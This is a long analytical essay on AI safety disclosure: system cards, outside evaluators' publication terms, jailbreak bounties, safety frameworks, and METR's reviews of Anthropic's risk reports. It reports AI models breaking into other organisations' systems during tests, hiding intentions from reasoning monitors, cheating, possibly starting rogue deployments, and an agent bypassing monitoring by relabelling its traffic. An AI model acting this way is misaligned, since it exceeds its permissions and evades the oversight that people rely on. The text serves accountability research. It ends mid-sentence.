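Bowen and colleagues found that OpenAI reported results for its o1 model both with and without safeguards. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models without saying how often they still refused, and didn't report the risk with safeguards on. Google reported only tests with safeguards for Gemini 1.5, although customers could retrain some versions of that model in ways that removed the safeguards. Meta published one sentence about its tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from Llama 3.1, stating that it hadn't detected a meaningful benefit to malicious users, and didn't specify which version of the model this applied to. The review describes individual documents without scoring them, so it can't be used to measure how far one company was ahead of another.

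Meta's disclosures had changed a great deal by 2026. It published a long report on its Muse Spark model, stating that without safeguards the model reached Meta's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and that safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI also described tests on versions of their models with the refusals removed or reduced. New laws may have contributed, since the European Code now calls for a comparison with and without safeguards, but companies also copy each other's reports, and it is difficult to separate the two influences.

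Even detailed reports tend to leave out what an expert would need to check them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three model reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a set of criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. All three reports fell short of the same seven criteria. They gave no example questions, no full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, and no concrete statement of what result would prove the company's conclusion wrong.

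A harmless example question would usually show how hard a test is. A company has even less reason to withhold what result would have changed its mind. An attacker would learn almost nothing from it, and without it the company can explain away any score. These three reports are a small sample and more than a year old, so current reports may be better.

### Who tests from outside, and who can publish

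Companies also differ in whether they name their outside testers and in what they let those testers publish. The table gives the Future of Life Institute's findings on testing before release.

| Company and model | Outside parties named | Publication terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AI Security Institute | Evaluators may publish after company review and possible redaction |
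| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute | OpenAI must approve results from before release |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis | The company publishes its own summary and has the final say |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Eight, including Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio | Not specified |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None | Not specified |
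| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None; it commissioned no such testing | Not applicable |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral | None | No public mention of testing |

These arrangements can change quickly because most are voluntary. In its 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute couldn't name any of Google DeepMind's outside testers and found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4. Both companies now name their testers. Others have moved in the opposite direction. xAI said in 2025 that it had commissioned outside tests of Grok 4, but it didn't answer the 2026 survey. Z.ai had reported tests by an academy under a Chinese ministry and had said that evaluators could publish without its approval. Anthropic now lists one outside tester instead of two. The earlier list included Apollo Research, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5.

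The length of access also matters, since a tester who finds nothing in a week may have run out of time. At both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the longest continuous access for any outside tester was between two and three weeks. Google DeepMind had reported between three and five weeks in 2025. OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5.5 finished only after many of its staff had started using the model, whereas Meta's finished before that point. A warning about internal use would therefore have come late at OpenAI, whether it was shared privately or published.

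OpenAI's terms are less restrictive than they first appear, because evaluators can repeat a test on the released model and publish the result without permission. Contract excerpts from OpenAI confirm this exception. It doesn't help with tests that require a version of the model without safeguards, because OpenAI never releases that version. Results on what GPT-5.5 could do for someone who bypassed every safeguard therefore stay under OpenAI's control longer than most other results, and they are among those outsiders most want.

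One of the excerpts also makes the terms of the agreement confidential, so an evaluator under that contract couldn't tell readers how far OpenAI had restricted the report unless OpenAI agreed. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the excerpts, since outsiders rarely see such terms.

Payment is another possible source of pressure. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both say that their payments never depend on the results, but a paid tester, like a SOC auditor, may still be reluctant to lose next year's contract. The institute recorded no financial ties between OpenAI and METR, CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute. It couldn't establish whether Anthropic's or Meta's testers were financially independent.

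Companies also run bug bounties, which pay members of the public to find flaws and can restrict publication even more. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Participants sign a confidentiality agreement and may disclose only that the program exists and that they took part. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that made GPT-5.5 answer all five of the company's questions about biological risks. Its confidentiality agreement covered every prompt, answer and finding. The institute's account of these programs gives no date after which finders could publish. Someone who accepts these terms seems to give up the option of publicizing a flaw that the company has ignored.

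The institute also looked for evidence that independent experts had verified that a company ran its own dangerous-capability tests properly and drew the right conclusions from them. It found no mention of such verification for any of the nine flagship models. OpenAI did have outsiders review its methods for gpt-oss, which wasn't its flagship. But for most models, readers can learn what outside testers found and still have no independent evidence about the company's own tests, which usually make up most of a system card.

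### Safety frameworks that are hard to check

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the Illinois audits will check whether they do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a quotation from the framework and a reason for each of the 780 scores, so companies can dispute individual judgments.

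The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best practice of any of the twelve on every criterion. On governance, which includes who can stop a release and who audits the decision, it would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. Companies could therefore improve a lot by adopting practices that others already use, which partly answers the objection that a standard borrowed from nuclear power may be too demanding for an industry as young as AI.

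The frameworks' vague wording is the most serious problem for disclosure. In many, the company "may consider" an important step such as a pause, or will take it "as appropriate". All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Some companies measure the risk from their models relative to what competitors have released, so the standard can fall without anyone rewriting it. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

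If a company promises only that it may consider pausing, an auditor can't find a violation. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. These laws could reward vagueness, since a company that commits to a precise threshold takes on a legal risk that a vaguer competitor avoids. Requiring developers to disclose a framework therefore does less good than it seems unless someone also sets minimum standards for its contents.

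The scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Scoring also involves judgment. The Future of Life Institute found safety frameworks similarly poor in 2026, but it used indicators and background evidence from SaferAI, the nonprofit where Stelling and colleagues did their study. The two assessments are therefore not fully independent, although different people did the grading.

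### Whether companies respond to published findings

If publication puts pressure on developers, they should respond when outsiders publish alarming findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, is the largest attempt to test this. The researchers collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations, published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings about frontier models. They classed 211 of these as bad news about a particular model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under the companies' own frameworks.

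Of those 211 findings, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. For each of the 179, the researchers checked whether the company had publicly documented a specific and proportionate response and linked it to the finding. Such a response could be a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The researchers found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%.

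A developer that quietly blocked a jailbreak, or fixed a flaw without saying who had reported it, would count as not having responded, so companies may have ignored fewer than 86% of the problems. If they had quietly fixed half of the 154 problems with no recorded response, the share without any response would be 43%. But a company can usually say that it has dealt with a finding without explaining how.

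Governments responded even less forcefully. The Belfer Center found that 40 of the 211 findings had been used in policy in some way, and only one case involved binding action. The study mostly covers the period before the Commission's enforcement powers began and before Illinois's first required audit, so a repeat in 2029 might produce different results.

These numbers give little support to confidential reporting, because the study covers only published findings and nobody has a comparable count of what developers do about private ones. Developers may fix more of the private findings, because the evaluator can give them the full attack and they don't need to worry about publicity, or they may fix fewer, because nobody will notice if they don't. A record of each finding and the developer's response, even with the details removed, would help to settle this.

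### What business customers can get

Business customers can often learn more than the public about a developer's security, for example from its SOC 2 report. The laws described above don't give them a similar advantage on model safety. The summaries required in California, New York and Illinois are public. European law entitles companies that build on a model to technical documents, but these are mainly required to cover what an engineer needs to connect the model to other software, while the test results go to regulators.

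AI-specific certificates fill only part of this gap. ISO 42001 is an international standard for how an organization manages its AI work, including who is responsible for risks and how the organization reviews them. A certificate means that an auditor found this kind of management system in place but, like a SOC 2 report, doesn't cover how a model behaves. AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents, fills more of the gap because it involves testing how the agent behaves. But an agent is a product built on a model, so a result for one company's customer-service agent may be of little use in judging another product that uses the same model.

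Large customers can try to negotiate for unpublished safety results, and some may well succeed. These contracts are usually confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many customers receive such results or how useful they are. Customers can also test a released model on their own tasks, and may learn more about how it handles drug doses, for example, than they would from any general report. But they can't easily test a version without safeguards or repeat months of work by biological weapons experts. For those results, most customers probably depend on the public system card.

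This weakens one argument for keeping safety results private, which is that the people who need them can already get them under a confidentiality agreement. That is largely true of a vendor's security controls, but a developer that withholds a result about model behavior from the public will often be withholding it from its customers too, unless it arranges separately to show them. An independently checked private report on model safety, written for customers, would therefore be a new service for most of them. It could add to what they know without replacing anything developers now publish.

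## Reviews by evaluators who saw both the private and public versions

Few people outside an AI company can tell how much its public risk reports leave out. METR can for several of Anthropic's reports, because Anthropic gave it internal material and let it comment publicly. METR has published five such reviews since October 2025. In all five, it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but often for reasons other than Anthropic's.

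### A question that changed the report

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through harmful actions of their own. METR received the unredacted report, a draft review by another team at Anthropic, samples of data from earlier tests, and the internal evidence that Opus 4 had not crossed one of the company's capability thresholds.

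Anthropic made small redactions about how it filters training data and trains its models, how one generation differs from the next, and how its internal research was going. It said it wanted to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that the redacted text fitted those reasons, and thought publishing it would have had little public benefit or even done harm.

Two of the redacted items mattered to METR's conclusions: an estimate of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4, and details about how Opus 4.1 differed from it. Anthropic kept this information private but, at METR's suggestion, told readers that it had shared it with METR. METR thought that was appropriate, although it couldn't verify the computing estimate.

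METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that it had not quietly trained away an ability that its thresholds measure. METR published the list without the answers. One answer concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it responds. If training penalizes a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out, and people who monitor its reasoning will miss them. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later published information about the problem in another model's system card.

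Anthropic found this mistake only because METR asked, so even an unredacted copy of the first draft would have given readers too much reassurance.

METR wanted to check Anthropic's answers with employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it finished the review. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though a single interview is weak evidence.

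An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published review lists 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, largely because Anthropic had dealt with the others. Readers got a better risk report but a less complete record of its original problems. For the next report, METR (2026) published separate reviews of the original and revised versions, and recommended that people read the review of the original.

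### What Anthropic never put in the report

The next report was about Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) describes five redactions, each marked with a footnote. Anthropic said that four of them protected intellectual property. METR mostly agreed, although it thought one of the four passages was only commercially sensitive. Anthropic attributed the fifth redaction to public safety, and METR would have added operational security as a reason. METR thought that publishing any of the five passages in full would have some downside for Anthropic and add little to the public's understanding of the risk, but that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside.

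Anthropic also privately answered more than two dozen questions from METR. These answers seem to have influenced METR more than the redacted passages did.

| What Anthropic told METR in private | Effect on METR's view |
|---|---|
| How Opus 4.6 differed from Opus 4.5 in scale and training | Good behavior by the older model was not strong evidence about the newer one |
| More results from a search for training tasks that reward seeking power | A significant objection became a minor one |
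| Problems with a test of whether the model could do suspicious tasks unnoticed | Slightly less worry about that ability, but slightly more about errors in other tests |
| Why the model refused fewer requests to help with AI safety research | METR dropped an objection |
| That the model generally mentions its cheating in its written reasoning | METR dropped an objection |

Some of these answers reassured METR and others worried it, so Anthropic wasn't simply keeping bad news private. But METR judged only the redactions. It didn't review whether Anthropic should have put the private answers in its report. A reader who looked for redactions would have found five, none of them very important. No footnote would have told that reader, for example, that the search of training tasks had failed to run on 4% of them. (Anthropic did a basic human check, which suggested that the missing tasks were no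 more worrying than the rest.)

A developer can follow strict redaction rules and still leave out information that an expert would want, because the rules apply only to what the developer has already written into the report. To get the missing information, the expert has to know what to ask for.

METR also objected to how Anthropic had summarized evidence that was already public. The risk report relied on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought Opus 4.6 could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. According to the system card, three of them had first said this was likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. Anyone could have found the changed answers in the system card, but someone who read only the risk report would have thought the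 staff had agreed from the start.

### When the evaluator agrees for other reasons

In May, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic again gave METR nonpublic material. There were no redactions for METR to comment on, but the argument still relied substantially on nonpublic evidence, and METR did not review Anthropic's decision to leave that evidence out.

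METR found the argument inadequate because the survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. With only the evidence in the report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence, mainly from outside Anthropic, that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field.

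A customer told only that METR agreed the risk was very low would have learned none of this, and might reasonably have taken that agreement as an endorsement of Anthropic's methods.

METR's disagreements were more serious in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August report using only the internal version, and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July, mainly because the models had limited abilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

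Examples that appeared only in the internal version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So in October, unlike in the two earlier reviews of redactions, the withheld material affected the assessment in a way the public would want to know about.

Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since details of a monitoring failure can help someone repeat it. METR's general finding is much less likely to do that. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Readers therefore learned that the monitoring was weaker than it looked, but not by how much. Publishing an approximate rate of missed cases might have given them that information without showing anyone how to avoid the monitors.

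Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August report that METR was reviewing, lists the scope and transparency of redactions among the changes to the company's safety policy. Anthropic also admits to some embarrassing failures in the report. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses one, in which AI agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions. Mowshowitz found Anthropic's report candid, presuming that the company had not silently left out anything worse. The public can't check that presumption, so it helps to have an outsider read both versions.

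### When most of the important evidence is secret

Anthropic withheld much more in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said these redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

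METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Even the table was difficult to write, because METR couldn't clearly describe some redactions without revealing what they covered.

Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about it. A confidential report works best when any competent expert would draw the same conclusion from the evidence, as with a missing laptop in a SOC 2 audit. Other experts might well have disagreed with METR here but had little to base a disagreement on.

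METR published a companion review the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic also described the speed-up differently in the public and private versions, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic called the speed-up significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative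 than "less than two".

Anthropic's public statement that the speed-up was below 2 was consistent with its central estimate, but a reader could easily have imagined a much smaller number. A year's research takes eight months at a speed-up of 1.5 and about six at 1.97. The public version also left out how uncertain Anthropic was. The trade-secret argument for the vaguer wording is fairly weak, because a competitor would have learned little more from "roughly two" than from the published statement.

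METR's review made the number public, but about three months later. Developers now release new models so often that a company may already be using a more capable model by the time a correction appears.

### One public report on four companies

METR tried a different process for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let METR test the strongest models they had in-house and read the models' full written reasoning. They also provided nonpublic information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI inside the companies, and how quickly AI was progressing.

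METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which nonpublic facts METR could disclose. METR used those facts and public evidence to write one report on the whole industry. The companies could not veto that report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but couldn't make it very hard to shut down. A company with a veto might have tried to block that conclusion, particularly since METR expected such deployments to become much harder to stop within months.

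Each company could also withdraw silently at any time before it approved the use of its nonpublic information. Suppose six companies joined such an exercise, METR found serious problems at two of them, and both withdrew. The public would see a report on four companies without serious problems and wouldn't know that two others had withdrawn. There is no sign that any company withdrew from METR's exercise, but the public wouldn't be able to detect a silent withdrawal.

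Anthropic's veto over the March review was in one respect less of a problem than this, because Anthropic let METR say throughout that the review was under way. Outsiders would therefore have noticed if it had never appeared. As in Grossman's model of the apple seller, silence is informative only if people know that the seller has something to disclose.

METR was unusually open about how its relationships with the companies had softened the report. It said that its dependence on good working relationships affected the design of the exercise, including the silent exit, and smaller decisions along the way. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

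METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it called that judgment subjective. The companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mark where they had been. METR stands by its conclusions, and readers have no particular reason to doubt them, but the report is probably gentler than one by an evaluator that didn't need the companies to invite it back. Customers choosing between AI models also didn't get the comparison between companies that they would probably have found most useful.

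### Investigations of particular incidents

On August 26, METR published its investigation of the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Cotra, who worked on it, says that METR aimed to give readers the evidence as well as its conclusions, and that a careful reader can interpret the incident about as well as Cotra can. METR described its methods in an appendix. Outsiders can dispute METR's reading of the published evidence, but without the prompts and code they can't repeat its analysis to see whether it missed anything. An investigation of one incident can't establish how common such behavior is.

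Preparing evidence for an evaluator can uncover problems before the evaluator reads it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

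Anthropic had found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set that its search had missed, which contained the fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Anthropic found no other case as serious as these four.

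The fourth incident was a break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 during a test in January 2026. In its March review of that model, METR wrote that weeks of public use without major incidents had made it more confident that the risk was very low. The break-in doesn't contradict this, because it happened in a test. But Anthropic didn't discover it until seven months after it happened, which suggests that a lack of known incidents is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, even to an evaluator with private access.

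### Cotra's case for publishing evidence

Cotra gives three arguments for publishing the evidence behind an evaluator's conclusions. It is useful to test them against the developers' main reply, that publication would give away trade secrets.

Cotra first argues that companies need to learn from one another's safety work before anyone can set serious common standards. Researchers at AI companies already read rivals' system cards and risk reports for ideas about alignment training and monitoring, but they rarely find enough detail to copy a method. Cotra says people have tried sharing the details privately and found it very difficult, for social and legal reasons.

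This argument conflicts directly with the protection of trade secrets, since Cotra wants competitors to be able to copy the work. The conflict is less serious when a company explains how it reviews suspicious transcripts, which helps rivals catch more misbehavior by their own models, than when it explains how it made training cheaper. Rivals can use cheaper training to build stronger models sooner, so the company loses its lead and the risk to everyone else may increase. The evidence in METR's November assessment was about faster AI research, so Anthropic had a stronger reason to redact it than it would have for most descriptions of safeguards.

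A company can lose money by publishing a safety technique even when society would gain. If it withholds whatever it considers commercially sensitive, it will therefore publish too little. When METR judges whether a redaction is reasonable, it weighs the company's interests against the public's, which is a better test than whether the company would prefer secrecy.

The second argument is that publication lets outside scientists take part. They may see problems that people in the industry miss, and they have less to gain from moving fast. Developers could instead give a few scientists confidential access. This would add expertise, but a scientist who disagreed with the company might be unable to publish the evidence, and the public would then have no good way to decide who was right.

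Cotra's third argument is that readers need evidence to judge the evaluator. The trade-secret reply is weakest against this argument, because an evaluator can disclose a lot about its own work without revealing anything valuable about the developer. It can publish its methods, the questions it asked, how much time it had, the terms of its contract, and a list of the evidence it had to leave out. METR already does much of this. These disclosures can't show that METR interpreted the hidden evidence correctly, but they help readers recognize a superficial review.

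Since Cotra accepts some redaction, the disagreement is mostly about who decides what counts as a trade secret.

### Promises of editorial independence

In September 2026, Amodei promised that evaluators could publish key findings without editorial control, and within days OpenAI said that they should have "editorial independence". Two people told Reuters that both companies had nevertheless sought control over publication because they feared that evaluators who worked inside one developer could carry its secrets to another. The parties were discussing whether a company's employees should watch evaluators as they worked, and whether to stop people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

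Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), which recounts the Reuters story, says that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators and that OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential information.

The companies could keep their promises in a narrow sense and still withhold a great deal. In the November assessment, for example, METR stated its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the best evidence for them. "Editorial independence" is worth much more if it also covers the evidence.

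Evaluators can reduce the risk of leaks through their staff without giving up control of what they publish. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. Having a company employee watch the evaluators would further reduce the risk, but it could make other employees less willing to tell the evaluators about problems. Private evaluation relies on those conversations because evaluators often don't know which documents to request until someone inside the company mentions a problem.

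### How far these cases can be trusted

METR says it accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them. It still depends on their cooperation. Of the 15 evaluation reports it lists, 12 came from partnerships with developers. METR wrote the other three, on DeepSeek and Qwen models, without any company's involvement.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would generally have a conflict of interest, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

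These are serious objections to treating METR as a regulator. They are less damaging to its published criticisms, because an evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic is unlikely to have called two of Anthropic's arguments inadequate. Readers have more reason to worry about what METR left unsaid, partly because of its own account of the Frontier Risk Report.

The cases are few and unrepresentative. One evaluator wrote all five reviews, and they all concern one developer, Anthropic, which volunteered for them. A developer that refuses such reviews may have more to hide, or it may worry more about leaks. Anthropic's redactions ranged from a few minor passages in 2025 to most of the important evidence in November 2026, so even Anthropic's reports have no typical level of redaction.

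METR has not yet published a review concluding that the risk from Anthropic's models was high. These cases therefore can't show whether Anthropic would allow such a conclusion to be published, or how much of the supporting evidence the public would see.

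## Arrangements that combine private and public reports

The terms an evaluator agrees to before starting work largely determine whether it can publish a damning conclusion. Other industries already combine private and public reports. A software vendor can show customers its SOC 2 report and publish a SOC 3 summary, and the US audit regulator keeps part of each inspection report private unless the inspected firm fails to fix the problems it describes. Proposals for AI differ in what each audience would receive and who could block publication.

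### How much to publish

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of reporting on embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators typically work in a developer's offices with access similar to an employee's. In the first such assessment, in March 2026, a METR evaluator spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR found that changing one setting relabeled an agent's traffic and let it bypass the monitoring entirely. Anthropic fixed another flaw, which had left some agent activity unmonitored, less than 24 hours after METR identified it.

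Someone testing the model from outside would have had little chance of finding either flaw, so the public depends on what the evaluator can publish. Charnock and colleagues describe four options and assume in each case that the developer gets the full findings. The table applies the options to METR's review.

| What the evaluator publishes | What the public would learn |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing, including that the review took place |
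| A statement that the review occurred | METR examined Anthropic's agent monitoring in March |
| A summary | METR had certain access, found several weaknesses and recommended fixes |
| A detailed report | How METR found the weaknesses, what evidence it has and which questions remain open |

Developers are most likely to agree to a review if the evaluator publishes nothing, because they can fix their flaws without embarrassment. But if they don't fix them, nobody outside knows to object. A bare statement that a review took place could mislead people into assuming the developer passed. A summary is more useful, though the developer and evaluator may argue over what belongs in it. For example, a developer might want to omit a near miss because it caused no harm, even if it exposed an important weakness. A detailed report lets other experts check the evaluator's reasoning, but it takes longer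 to prepare and is more likely to reveal secrets.

Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every three months. The developer would respond publicly, stating which recommendations it will adopt and when, and why it rejects any others. Researchers could then track what developers do about evaluators' findings, including findings that would otherwise have stayed private.

Developers may refuse these terms as long as assessments are voluntary, though Anthropic has publicly committed to giving evaluators permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists embedded evaluators among five principles for AI legislation. A law could require both access and publication, so that evaluators wouldn't have to give up one to get the other.

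### Redactions, vetoes and exit clauses

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have editorial control over their reports. The developer would have a limited time to point out factual errors and request redactions, which could cover only certain kinds of sensitive information.

Their redaction rules resemble those Amodei proposed in a September essay. Charnock and colleagues describe his proposal as allowing a developer to redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding simply because it was unfavorable. In the same essay, Amodei acknowledged that although Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

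The exception for commercially sensitive information could undo much of this rule, since almost any bad finding might cost the developer a sale. It would help to ask how the developer would lose the money. If a competitor could copy a training method from the report, the developer has a reasonable case for redacting the method. If customers would leave after learning that the monitoring was weak, the developer is objecting to the finding itself.

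Evaluators would also say whether any redaction was important to their conclusions, as METR had the right to do in its November reviews of Anthropic. If an evaluator concluded that a developer's monitoring was adequate and the developer redacted two passages, readers would know whether they could judge that conclusion from the published evidence or had to rely partly on the evaluator's word.

They still wouldn't know whether the missing passage made the monitoring look better or worse, but the evaluator could often tell them that without giving away a secret.

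Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block the findings as long as the public still learned the review's purpose and dates. This might persuade a nervous developer to take part. Readers would suspect bad news whenever a developer used the clause, but they couldn't tell a minor embarrassment from an emergency. The clause would also defeat the rule against redacting unfavorable findings, since the developer could block all of them at once. Charnock and colleagues conclude that evaluators need a guarantee that developers can't block their findings.

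Anthropic's terms have moved in this direction. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but METR describes only a right to redact nonpublic information for the November assessment. That right is still much broader than the one Charnock and colleagues recommend. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, OpenAI could similarly redact anything nonpublic except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms.

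A developer can also keep a subject out of a report by excluding it from the investigation. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, the agreed scope of the Hugging Face investigation left out how the models' behavior had arisen during training. OpenAI said in its own published account that training had reinforced complex cheating, but the investigators couldn't check this. Evaluators should therefore publish a list of the important questions they weren't allowed to investigate.

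If a developer ignores a serious finding, the evaluator needs a way to raise it with someone else. Charnock and colleagues suggest starting with a senior employee responsible for safety, then going to the board or another oversight body. In exceptional cases, the evaluator could send a government body a largely unredacted report. The employee may have reasons to play down a problem that is expensive to fix, and a board can help only if it is independent enough to overrule management. METR's public report on its March review describes no formal escalation procedure, so it is unclear what METR could have done if Anthropic had refused to fix the monitoring.

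A private report may not stay private, because courts can sometimes compel a company to produce documents it has shared with outsiders. Charnock and colleagues warn that this risk may make developers reluctant to share incident reports or board minutes with evaluators.

### What an assurance level tells a reader

A public summary is easier to interpret if readers know how much the evaluator could check. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. Auditors at higher levels get deeper access, which can include a model's internals, its training records, the company's use of computing power, and staff interviews.

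| Level | What the auditor can check | Current status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More nonpublic information and more of the company as a whole, with less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
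| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, practices and risks, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A reader who sees only the level learns how thoroughly the auditor could investigate, but not what the auditor found. A company could pass an AAL-1 audit and still have serious problems, or fail an AAL-2 audit because it uncovered problems a shallower audit would have missed. If companies advertised the level without the conclusion, the level would have the same weakness as a badge announcing a SOC 2 report.

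The level is much more useful alongside a conclusion. Suppose that 40% of models have a serious flaw. One kind of audit catches it 30% of the time and a deeper one catches it 80% of the time, and neither raises false alarms. A clean result from the first audit lowers the chance of the flaw to about 32%, while a clean result from the second lowers it to about 12%. Real auditors would need a long record of audits to estimate such rates, so for now readers can use the levels to rank audits but not to calculate how much a clean result reduces the chance of a flaw.

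Readers also need to know when the audit was done and what it covered, because a new model or a change to the monitoring can make its conclusion obsolete within days. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire automatically when their main assumptions stop being true. They also propose an official body, modeled on the US audit regulator, to check the auditors, since a lenient auditor with excellent access can still miss or excuse a problem.

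### A test in which neither side sees the other's secrets

Some of the conflict over access comes from the way evaluators test models. An evaluator that tests a model on the developer's servers has to send its questions there, and the developer might train later models on them. To avoid this, the developer could give the evaluator the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, but a leak of the weights would let others copy the model.

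In August 2026 Google and several partners announced a way around this problem. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe tests of a small Gemini model in which the evaluators couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the questions. One evaluator was AVERI, a research institute led by Miles Brundage, the lead author of the paper on assurance levels. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions from an MLCommons safety benchmark. The nonprofit OpenMined supplied the software that coordinated the test, which worked as follows:

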